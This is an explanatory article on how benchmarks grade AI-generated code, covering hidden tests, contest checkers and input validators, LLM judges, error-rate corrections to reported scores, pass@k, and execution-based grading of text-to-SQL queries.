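# Grading AI-generated code when many answers are correct: hidden tests, output comparison and language-model judges

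## What a grader of code compares, and the two ways it can be wrong

People who build and use language models need to know how often the models write correct programs. They usually find out with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that each model attempts. A task may ask for a short function, a bug fix in a large project, a chart, a web page or a small game. Reading thousands of answers by hand costs too much, so a benchmark includes a grader, an automatic procedure that takes a submitted program and returns a pass, a fail or a score.

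Programming tasks almost always have more than one correct answer, so a grader can't simply look for a single one. Two programmers can correctly sort the same list with different algorithms and variable names, and on many tasks even the correct outputs differ. The benchmark's builder usually has one known correct answer, called the reference solution (for a bug fix, the reference patch).

The builder can then write hidden tests, which the model is never shown and which determine whether its program passes. A grader can also compare the program or its output with the reference, or pass the work to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares code or its outputs. The judge may use a rubric, a list of separate criteria, often weighted, that it marks as met or not met.

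### What the grader inspects, and what it holds that against

Writers on evaluation tend to sort graders into two kinds. Execution-based grading runs the program and checks how it behaves on chosen inputs. Artifact-based grading inspects or compares either the source code or something the program produces, such as a table, an image or a page. The comparison may be based on exact match, pixels, meaning or a judge's opinion.

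These labels combine the choice of what the grader inspects with the choice of what standard it applies. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in its formal definition of an LLM judge, which takes the item being judged, the criteria and an optional reference as separate inputs. The same separation works for every grader of code.

| What the grader inspects | Against a reference | Against a stated property | By a judge's reading |
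|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Overlap with the text of a reference solution | The code compiles | A model reads the code beside the task |
| Behaviour | Same results as the reference on the same inputs | A falling character slows down when it glides | A model reads a log of the run |
| Product | The output file equals a stored file | The saved game level contains six named objects | A model looks at a screenshot |

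The two kinds of grading also overlap, because many artifacts exist only after the program has run. A test that calls a function and compares the returned value with an expected one counts as execution-based, but it also compares two artifacts. Similarly, a browser has to run a page to produce a screenshot, even though comparing two screenshots counts as artifact-based.

The same submission can pass or fail depending on what the grader inspects. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) gave coding agents (language models that work through a task with tools) 70 tasks in Unreal Engine, a system for building video games. Its grader compiles the project, loads the saved files to check for required parts, and plays the game in fixed time steps while testing stated conditions, though not every task needs every check. In ten gameplay tasks, the agents had to use Blueprint, the engine's visual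 programming system. With one set of tools, 45 submissions for these tasks arrived on time and passed the file checks, but 19 of them (42.2%) then failed in the running game. With another set of tools, 20 of 40 failed at that stage. A grader that checked only the files would have passed seven submissions in which a gliding ability had the right parts and switched on, but the character did not glide.

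The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on what they can see. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks in which agents operate desktop software. A hard-coded verifier, which reads the exact state of the application, agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge agreed on 95. The judge saw only a narrow window of the terminal and had to infer the rest, so some of the gap may be due to missing evidence rather than poor judgment.

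The top left cell of the table, source text against a reference, is where automatic grading of generated code largely began. Researchers borrowed BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words a candidate shares with a reference. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, showed how badly this can go. A function that should return the mean of an array returned the wrong variable, and still scored 95.47 out of 100. Their replacement was a weighted sum:

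CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU with extra weight on keywords + γ · syntax-tree match + δ · data-flow match

The data-flow term, which tracks where each variable's value comes from, is meant to catch the wrong return value. But the score still measures resemblance to one program. In another of the paper's examples, a correct answer that differed from the reference only in the name of a local variable scored higher on CodeBLEU than on BLEU, but still fell short of full marks.

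In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against using text-similarity scores to measure correctness. The BLEU scores of right and wrong programs written by their model overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher. They graded by unit tests instead, on a new benchmark called HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses a similarity score, CodeBLEU, as a smooth signal of whether training is stable, but never to select a model.

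### A small example: two key orders

Suppose a program must read a list of people and print the oldest person's name and age as JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of keys and values. The reference solution prints `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}`. Here is how three graders would treat four other outputs.

| Output | Exact match | Parse, then compare | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"age": 36, "name": "Ada"}` | Reject | Accept | Very likely accepts |
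| `{"name": "Ada", "age": "36"}` | Reject | Reject | Could go either way |
| `{"name": "Ada", "age": 63}` | Reject | Reject | Should reject, may slip |
| `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36` | Reject | Reject: does not parse | May overlook the missing brace |

The output in the top row is correct, since JSON treats the pairs in an object as unordered. Exact match rejects it because the characters differ. Parsing both texts into data before comparing them removes the difference. An LLM judge will probably also treat the order as irrelevant, but its verdict may change from one run to the next.

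The row with `"36"` in quotation marks is harder to grade. Parsing yields text where the reference has a number, so the comparison fails. If the instructions required a number, the program is wrong, but if they didn't specify types, the grader is applying a rule that nobody stated. Someone has to decide which differences matter, because no comparison method can determine that. Parsing only makes it convenient to carry out one such decision, which is to ignore key order.

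A validity pre-check would catch the missing brace in the last row. This is a quick test, run before scoring, of whether the code parses, compiles or renders. Parse-then-compare already includes one. For an LLM judge it has to be a separate step, and it is more useful there because the judge may overlook a syntax error. A syntax check can protect a judge of source code in the same way. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, most often scores a task by first applying a gate, such as whether a file parses without error. Failing the gate sets the whole score to zero, and quality is measured only if the task passes. A gate can also reject good work. If our program printed a harmless status line above its JSON, a strict parser would reject the entire output.

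Graders can also run in sequence. For web-search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) tries exact match first and sends only the extracted answers that fail to an LLM judge. The judge can then accept correct answers that are worded differently, though it may also accept some wrong ones. Any answer that exact match wrongly accepted stays accepted, because it never reaches the judge.

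### The test oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty long before language models. Every test needs some way to determine whether the result is correct. This is called the test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. The oracle may be a stored answer, a formal specification, another program or a person. Judging results reliably is much harder than generating inputs, which can easily be produced by the million.

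In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. She and Davis developed one response, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second, independently written version of the program whose output should match that of the first. A reference solution that a benchmark runs beside the model's program serves much the same purpose. Agreement is good evidence that both are correct, though they can share a mistake.

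*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), defines an oracle as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false. It is partial because it gives no verdict for some behaviour. The survey compares the oracle with an imaginary ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. In general, no oracle can have both.

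Partial oracles can still catch many faults. A crash is a fault under almost any specification. Testers can also check metamorphic relations, which link the results of several runs of one program, when nobody knows the right answer to any single run. If a program computes eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. In the JSON task, shuffling the list of people should not change who is oldest.

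Shuffling the list can change a correct program's answer when two people share the highest age. A program that keeps the first one it finds may print a different name after the shuffle, and both names fit the instructions. The reference solution prints only one of them, so a grader that uses it as the oracle fails every program that prints the other.

"Many correct answers" therefore covers two situations that need different grading methods. If all correct programs produce the same output, the grader can run each program and compare its output with a single reference. When correct outputs can differ, one reference is not enough, and the grader needs a checker, a small program that decides whether an output meets the conditions of the problem. Programming contests rely on checkers. For the JSON task, a checker would confirm that the person is on the list with the stated age and that nobody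 listed is older.

Bug fixes in real projects present the same problem. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a project's history holds only one fix per issue, though many may be possible. A score based on resemblance to that fix therefore fails valid fixes that look different. Hidden tests can do the same if their author wrote them with the reference patch in mind. A grader cannot, in general, prove that a submission always behaves like the reference, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. It has to test a sample of inputs, which may miss those where the two programs differ.

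### False rejects, false accepts and the reported score

A grader can fail a correct program, which is a false reject, or pass a wrong one, which is a false accept. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors the "false alarm" and the "miss", and concludes that an oracle is better seen as a useful but fallible aid to a decision.

Both errors occur in well-known benchmarks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a trap in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a good script saved elsewhere fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks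 because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as success.

A test suite with too few tests can pass wrong programs, and this error is easy to miss. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold and corrected some of its reference solutions. Almost every model's score then fell, by up to 19.3% when each model had one attempt per problem.

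A little algebra shows what such errors do to a score. Let s be the true success rate, the share of submitted programs that are really correct. Let r be the false-reject rate, the share of correct programs that the grader fails, and a the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that it passes. The passes then come from two groups. Correct programs contribute s(1 − r), and wrong ones contribute (1 − s)a. The reported pass rate p is the sum:

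p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Collecting the terms in s gives p = a + s(1 − r − a), and so, provided that 1 − r − a is not zero:

s = (p − a) / (1 − r − a)

If 60% of programs are correct (s = 0.60) and the grader rejects 15% of correct programs (r = 0.15) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (a = 0.10), correct programs contribute 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 to the benchmark score and wrong ones 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, for a total of 0.55. Subtracting a from this score and dividing by 1 − r − a recovers the true share: (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.60. The score is only five points too low because the wrong programs accepted (0.04) partly offset the correct programs rejected (0.09). One in five of the failed programs (0.09 out of 0.45) was correct.

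The grader scores a model too high if its true rate is below a certain point and too low if it is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive that point in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the notation here it is s = a / (a + r), which is 0.40 with our rates. The grader also shrinks the differences between models, so two models with true rates of 0.60 and 0.70 score 0.55 and 0.625.

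Rogan and Gladen published the inverse formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for LLM judges. It also applies to hidden tests, since nothing in it is specific to judges. The formula requires values for r and a, which have to be estimated from cases where the truth is already known. Lee and colleagues use a sample labelled by humans. In one of their settings (r = 0.10, a = 0.30, p = 0.30, and a very large test set), it takes about 200 labelled examples to get an interval for the true rate that is narrower than 0.1. The oracle problem therefore remains, but only for a sample small enough to label by hand.

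Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction fails. When 1 − r − a is small, the formula divides by a number near zero, so small errors in r or a become large errors in s. A worse problem arises in comparing models when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose the true share of correct programs is 0.65 for model B and 0.60 for model A, but B writes in an unusual style, so the grader rejects 30% of its correct programs instead of 15%. With a still at 0.10, B's reported rate is 0.49 and A's is 0.55. Correcting B's rate with A's error rates raises it only to 0.52, so B still ranks below A. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, on the biology questions of a multiple-subject exam, where the corrected comparison gave the wrong order with high confidence. The remedy is to measure r and a separately for each model,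 which takes much of the labour that the automatic grader was meant to save.

### Several attempts: pass@k

Models give different answers on different tries, and benchmarks often allow for this with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes the grader. Making exactly k attempts and noting whether any passed gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts (200 in their case), count the c that pass, and compute for each task

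pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With 10 attempts of which 3 pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate. Their model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

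The "pass" in pass@k is the grader's verdict, so false accepts can inflate the score more as k grows. For a model that never solves a task and a grader with a = 0.10, pass@10 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65, if the grader's mistakes were independent across attempts. If the grader instead accepted every attempt on the same tenth of the tasks and none on the rest, pass@10 would stay at 0.10. Real graders presumably fall between these two cases, since a test suite that misses a bug in one program tends to miss it in similar programs.

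When a grader wrongly rejects every correct attempt at a task, retrying doesn't help. According to Anthropic, if a strong model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task or the grader is broken.

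## Programming contests: a checker for problems with many correct outputs

Programming contests relied on automatic graders long before language models could write code, and many code benchmarks now reuse contest problems. In a typical contest, contestants have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem statement describes the input a program will read and the output it must print, with a few small examples. Contestants send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests.

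*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on an early contest-solving system, uses as its example a problem called Backspace from Codeforces, a popular contest site. Given two strings, the program must print YES if someone could produce the second by typing the first and pressing Backspace instead of some of its letters, and NO otherwise. The examples in the problem statement are a few letters long, but hidden inputs can contain strings of 100,000 letters. The program may use two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. The server accepts it only if it prints the right output for every hidden test within both limits, so a correct method that is too slow is rejected.

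Each pair of strings in Backspace has one right answer, so the server can compare the program's output with a stored answer. The comparison only has to allow for some differences in capitalization, because the problem statement also allows "Yes" and "yes".

### A checker for orderings

A problem might give three tasks, numbered 1 to 3, and ask for any order that satisfies the constraints "1 before 3" and "2 before 3". Both "1 2 3" and "2 1 3" are correct. If the stored answer is "1 2 3", exact comparison rejects "2 1 3". Sorting the numbers before comparing would accept both, but it would also accept "3 2 1", which breaks both constraints.

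Storing every correct output is not practical either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, note that n tasks can have up to n! valid orders, which for 20 tasks is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A checker tests the conditions of the problem instead:

```
read n and the constraints from the test input
read the program's output as a list
set place[t] = 0 for every task t
if the list does not contain each of 1..n exactly once: reject
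for i from 1 to n: place[list[i]] = i
for each constraint "a before b":
    if place[a] > place[b]: reject
accept
```

| Output | Exact comparison with "1 2 3" | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| `1 2 3` | Accept | Accept |
| `2 1 3` | Reject | Accept |
| `1 3 2` | Reject | Reject: 2 comes after 3 |
| `1 2` | Reject | Reject: 3 is missing |

This checker never uses the stored answer. It doesn't need to, because verifying an answer is often easier than finding one. Ordering tasks is fairly easy, but finding a route through a road network that visits every town exactly once may take a very long search. To verify such a route, a checker only has to confirm that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next.

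Some conditions are harder to verify, such as whether a route is the shortest possible. A checker can add up a route's length, but it can't easily determine whether a shorter route exists. It can instead take the best length from the reference solution and accept any valid route of that length. The checkers in *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running such tests at scale, therefore read the test input, the reference output and the output under test. To save time, ScaleBox runs a checker only when exact comparison fails.

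Problems with several correct outputs are common. Wang and colleagues estimate that they make up about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 25.4% of the problems in its collection needed more than a plain text comparison.

Many benchmarks have no checkers. Li and colleagues compared each output with the one printed by most of the correct human programs, and acknowledged that this could underestimate their model. They also considered accepting any output that a correct human program had printed, but found that this produced many more false accepts. LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of recent contest problems, compares each output with one stored answer. *GVS5H* (2026) found four problems that allow other answers in a subset of the benchmark, and the benchmark's own list of errors has eleven more. The paper also found a fault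 in how the grader passes input to Python programs. Programs that read their input in one particular way received the first line over and over, and the grader failed 86% of them, compared with 18% of the others.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) submits programs to the contest sites, which have the original tests and checkers, so it doesn't have to rebuild the grader. This is practical for an occasional evaluation, but He and colleagues found it far too slow for training a model, which can require grading hundreds of programs per problem.

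### Too few tests

Even a perfect checker will pass a wrong program if none of the test inputs exposes the mistake. Researchers often lack such inputs because most contest sites keep their tests private. Codeforces shows some of its tests but cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. Li and colleagues therefore missed many of the large tests when they collected Codeforces tests for their dataset, CodeContests.

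To see how much this mattered, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. They did the same for HumanEval and APPS, an earlier collection of programming problems.

| Tests | Average number per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
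| CodeContests, as collected | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which Li and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the share of passing programs that are wrong. It differs from the false-accept rate a of the previous section, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, and it also depends on how often the model is right. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the tests pass only 1% of wrong programs, about 91% of the passing programs will be wrong. Li and colleagues drew a million attempts per problem for CodeContests and only 200 for HumanEval, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

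They made the added tests by mutating existing inputs, which means making small random changes such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. Wrong programs almost disappeared from the sample, but slow ones did not, because a small change to a short input leaves it short, and a slow program can handle short inputs in time.

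*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* built a larger test set for HumanEval by combining inputs from a language model with mutation. The larger set lowered almost every model's score. A version 47 times smaller, made of well-chosen inputs, caught nearly as many mistakes, so most of the extra tests were redundant.

### Input validators

Mutation can also produce inputs that break the rules of the problem. The ordering problem guarantees that at least one valid order exists. If the input is "1 before 2" and "2 before 3", and a mutation lowers the last number by one, the second constraint becomes "2 before 2", which no order can satisfy. A correct program relies on the guarantee, so on this input it may crash, run forever or print an incomplete list. The grader is likely to reject the program in any of these cases, and a single such test can make a problem impossible to pass.

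An input validator prevents this. It is a small program that checks, before grading, that a test input obeys the limits in the problem statement. For the ordering problem, it would check that each constraint names two tasks between 1 and n and that the constraints contain no cycle. The checker, by contrast, examines what a submission prints. Human authors need validators too. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest.

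Wang and colleagues wrote validators for CodeContests and ran them on 1.18 million of its added tests. Only 67.1% of the tests passed. Illegal inputs had got through even though 30 correct programs agreed on the outputs. Programs can agree on an illegal input if they all mishandle it in the same way.

Wang and colleagues then measured the effect on grading, using 10,166 problems and 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect per problem. For each problem they computed the true-positive rate, the share of correct programs that pass, and the true-negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that fail. In the previous section's notation, these are 1 − r and 1 − a. On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, which they attribute to illegal inputs and the lack of checkers.

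Illegal inputs can also make weak tests look strong, because they fail wrong programs along with correct ones. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the last of a dataset's few illegal inputs. The true-negative rate fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

### Letting models write the tests

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write the tests. A model can't reliably type out a network with a million roads, but it can write a short program, called a generator, that produces one. For *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues had one agent write a generator and another write a validator to check its inputs. The first agent used the validator's error messages to revise the generator until every input passed. A third agent chose a ready-made checker for problems with a single correct output and wrote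 new checkers for the rest.

*CodeContests+* counted the problems whose tests passed at least 90% of correct programs and failed at least 90% of wrong ones. With an average of 25 tests per problem, its dataset had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, which averaged 101 tests. With an average of 98 tests, it had almost twice as many as CodeContests.

He et al. concentrated on inputs that break plausible but flawed programs. In one of their examples, a program must compute the total distance from every point of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, where paths are short, but too slow on a tree that forms one long chain. They asked a model to describe such flawed solutions and then write generators for inputs that would make them fail. They took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with each other.

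The resulting dataset, HardTests, improved grading most for weaker models. Among programs by a small model with 7 billion parameters, 79% of those that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 52% of those that passed the CodeContests tests. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 85%. On the hardest problems, only 56% of the smaller model's programs that passed HardTests were correct. Among human submissions, 79% of those that passed HardTests were correct, slightly below the 81% for TACO, a dataset for which a model wrote the inputs directly. But HardTests failed 7% of correct programs, compared with 19% for TACO.

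Better tests also helped in training. He et al. trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each program that passed. Training with TACO's tests raised its pass@10 on 105 LiveCodeBench problems from 56.2% to 57.1%, while training on the same problems with HardTests raised it to 64.8%.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, added a selection step in which a model writes three validators and the system keeps the one that does best on 40 sample inputs, 10 legal and 30 barely illegal. The system chooses a checker in a similar way. They compared the result with four earlier datasets on 7,538 problems and 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. Shi and colleagues later ran a comparison that included 1,000 problems that need a checker. The table converts both sets of results into error rates.

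| Tests | False rejects, Zhou and colleagues | False accepts, Zhou and colleagues | False rejects, Shi and colleagues | False accepts, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 7.7% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 11.5% | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 12.1% | 13.4% | 24.6% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| AutoCode | 14.1% | 3.7% | – | – |
| CodeContests++ (from *CodeHacker*) | – | – | 3.6% | 4.0% |

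The two comparisons disagree widely about the same datasets, probably in part because Shi and colleagues first removed illegal inputs and used their own corrected checkers for every dataset. Removing inputs that every program fails would lower false rejects and raise false accepts, as happened with CodeContests. But the removal can't explain the gap for CodeContests+, because nearly all of its inputs were already legal. Shi and colleagues also copied the compiler setup of Codeforces, and the two teams used different samples of problems. A false-reject rate therefore depends on the whole grading setup, and someone who downloads only the test files may get a different rate.

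The low error rates in the last two rows also have caveats. CodeContests++ adds tests that an agent wrote after studying specific wrong programs that had passed, so it may catch fewer mistakes in programs the agent hasn't seen. AutoCode agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time on a newer set of 720 Codeforces problems, but for that set a stronger model wrote the tests, and the graded programs were written by language models instead of people.

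### Mistakes in the official tests

All these rates depend on the contest site's verdicts being correct. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tested that assumption on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They gave coding agents a problem statement and one correct solution, and asked for inputs that would expose mistakes. They then ran 20,375 officially accepted submissions to 106 problems on those inputs. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents' combined tests exposed 906 (4.4%).

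The team counted a program as wrong only if, on some legal input, its output differed from the one that eight accepted solutions supported. They discarded another 1,094 suspected programs because every input that broke them was illegal. Without validators to reject such inputs, more than half of the reported mistakes would have been spurious. Even eight solutions could mislead, as when a majority vote of 80 accepted programs overturned 125 of one agent's findings, 123 of them from a single problem.

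The official tests were still slightly better at catching ordinary mistakes. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6% of the logic errors, while the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The agents are more useful where no official tests are available. On 41 recent Codeforces problems, one agent's tests caught 95% of 63 wrong programs, compared with 81% for the *CodeContests+* method. Xie and colleagues' audit did not cover checkers because they left out problems with several correct outputs, where accepted programs can disagree.

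Official tests can also miss slow programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission that got full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem about cows that play a game. For every group of c cows with the same strategy, the program ran a loop of c² steps. An agent noticed the loop and wrote an input that put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the program needed 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit.

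### When the checker has a bug

A checker grades every submission to a problem, so a single bug in it can affect all of them. Suppose the ordering checker lacked the line that requires each task to appear exactly once. If a program printed nothing, every place would stay at 0, no constraint would fail, and the checker would accept the empty output on every test.

Bugs can also make a checker too strict. Wang and colleagues report that the checkers their agent wrote rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. As a safeguard, they required each checker to accept the sample output from the problem statement. This catches checkers that crash or misread the format. But a checker that only compares the output with the reference also passes, because the sample output serves as both. Exposing that bug requires a correct answer that differs from the reference.

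Shi and colleagues automated this. A model gives the checker wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that differ from the reference. If the checker accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one, the team revises the checker. Because the model may be mistaken about which outputs are correct, it uses only tiny inputs and must show its reasoning, and a second model must confirm the result.

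On the 1,000 problems that need a checker, these repairs raised the true-positive rate from 95.5% to 96.6% and the true-negative rate from 82.1% to 84.0%. Adding harder test inputs then raised the true-negative rate to 96.1%, so most of the false accepts came from weak tests rather than faulty checkers.

Human experts had to write or repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems. Checking the output is sometimes a hard problem in itself, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Validating the input can also be hard. If the input is supposed to be a road network with a route that visits every town exactly once, checking the output is still easy, but the validator has to establish that such a route exists.

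## Database queries: comparing the tables that two queries return

In text-to-SQL, a model receives the layout of a database and a question in ordinary language. It answers with a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The grader usually runs this query and a reference query written by a person, then compares the tables they return.

Most of the research uses two benchmarks, *Spider* and BIRD. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced *Spider*, which has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, most of them much larger than *Spider*'s, and adds hints that explain specialist terms. Researchers mostly use BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions, or Mini-Dev, an official subset of 500.

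### Who earns the most?

Suppose a database has one table, called `employees`:

| name | department | salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | 95,000 |
| Ben | Support | 80,000 |
| Chloe | Sales | 70,000 |
| Dev | Support | 60,000 |

Suppose the question is "Who earns the most?" The reference query sorts everyone by salary and keeps the top row. The model's query selects everyone whose salary equals the maximum.

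```
LIMIT query (the reference):
SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1

MAX query (from the model):
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees)
```

Both queries return Ana. If Ben gets a raise to 95,000, the MAX query returns Ana and Ben, but the LIMIT query still returns only one of them, and it doesn't specify which.

The MAX query answers the question as worded, because both people earn the most after the raise. The LIMIT query is fine if ties can't happen, or if the person asking wants one name and doesn't care which. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) accepts both kinds of query as different readings of the question. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example but treats the reference query as wrong. The problem is common. Pourreza and Rafiei found LIMIT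 1 in about 16% of the reference queries in both development sets.

Here is how each grading method would treat the MAX query:

| Method | What it compares | No tie in the data | Tie in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | Text of the queries | Reject | Reject |
| Clause match | Parts of the queries | Reject | Reject |
| Execution accuracy | Results on one database | Accept | Reject |
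| Test-suite accuracy | Results on many generated databases | Accept, unless a generated database has a tie | Mostly the same, since it generates its own data |
| LLM judge | Meaning of the queries | Probably accept | Probably accept |

### Comparing the queries themselves

Exact string match passes a query only if its text is identical to the reference query's, so a query that lists the same two conditions in the opposite order fails. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) also lists this metric as logical form accuracy.

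Spider's clause match splits both queries into clauses, such as SELECT, WHERE and ORDER BY, and compares the contents of each one in any order, so two queries that list the same columns in a different order still match. It doesn't check constants, so a query for salaries over 65,000 matches one for salaries over 10. The best model scored only 12.4% by this measure when the benchmark came out.

Clause match still marks a query wrong if it does the same thing as the reference query with different clauses. *ETM* (2024) gives the example of finding the greatest weight in a table of dogs, either with MAX or by sorting the weights and keeping the first. Unlike in our salary example, both queries return the same answer even if two dogs tie, because the question asks for the weight and not the dog.

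Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured these errors on the output of 21 systems. They first fixed a bug that made Spider's script ignore the conditions for joining tables. After the fix, clause match wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It wrongly accepted 0.5%.

### Comparing the results on one database

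Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's query and the reference query return the same result, but "the same" has to be defined. Suppose the question is "Which departments do people earning over 65,000 work in?" and the reference query returns one row per person: Sales, Support, Sales.

| Rows returned | Compared as a list | Order ignored, duplicates counted | Compared as a set |
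|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Sales, Support | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Sales, Support | Reject | Reject | Accept |

BIRD compares the two tables as sets of rows, ignoring row order and duplicates, as *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) explains. That works well here, because the repeated "Sales" adds nothing. But if the question is "List the staff from highest to lowest salary", a query that returns the right rows unsorted will pass. A query can also pass after dropping one of two equal salaries, even when the question asks for everyone's salary.

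Columns cause similar problems. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a query fails because it returns the last name before the first name. Zhong and colleagues ignore column order, but their method still rejects tables with extra columns. They point out that someone who asks "who is the oldest person?" might be happy to get both a name and an age. Accepting any table that contains the reference's columns would be too lenient, since a query could then return every column and leave the reader to find the answer. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) also describes BIRD's column rule as too strict, and recommends checking against several acceptable queries.

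### Finding data on which two queries differ

Execution accuracy passes a wrong query if the mistake doesn't change the result on the test database. Kim and colleagues give the example of a query that should find the student with the highest score but considers only students under 19. It passes because the database has no students aged 19 or older.

Test-suite accuracy, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, runs both queries on many generated databases and requires the results to match on all of them. They build the databases for each reference query in three steps:

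1. Make near copies of the reference, each with one change. For example, `salary > 65000` might become `salary >= 65000`, or part of the query might disappear. They made 94 copies per query on average.
2. Fill the tables with random values, and mix in constants from the reference and values close to them, so that someone is likely to earn exactly 65,000.
3. Go through 1,000 such databases, and keep one only if it separates the reference from a near copy that none of the databases kept so far can separate.

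This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together distinguished the reference query from over 99% of its near copies. Judged against this test suite, execution on Spider's original databases wrongly accepted 6.5% of the systems' queries, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that clause match had rejected and the test suite had accepted, and found that all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

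The test suite would probably not separate our two salary queries. It draws random numbers from a range of about 2⁶⁴ values, so two employees will almost never share the top salary. The constants it mixes in can repeat, but they are usually tiny compared with the random numbers. No near copy needs a tie to expose it, so the third step doesn't select for databases that contain one. Zhong and colleagues mention that their databases similarly couldn't separate a query for dogs "younger than average" from one for dogs "no older than average", because the results differ only if a dog is exactly average age.

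Pourreza and Rafiei found that Spider's scripts accepted a MAX query in place of a LIMIT query for a question about stadiums. They then rewrote the reference queries that used LIMIT 1 to return all ties, repaired some ambiguous groupings, and graded the new references against the old ones. The rewritten set scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD, so about 80 of the 206 queries they changed in Spider failed, as did about 48 of the 252 in BIRD, although the changes only removed an arbitrary choice between rows.

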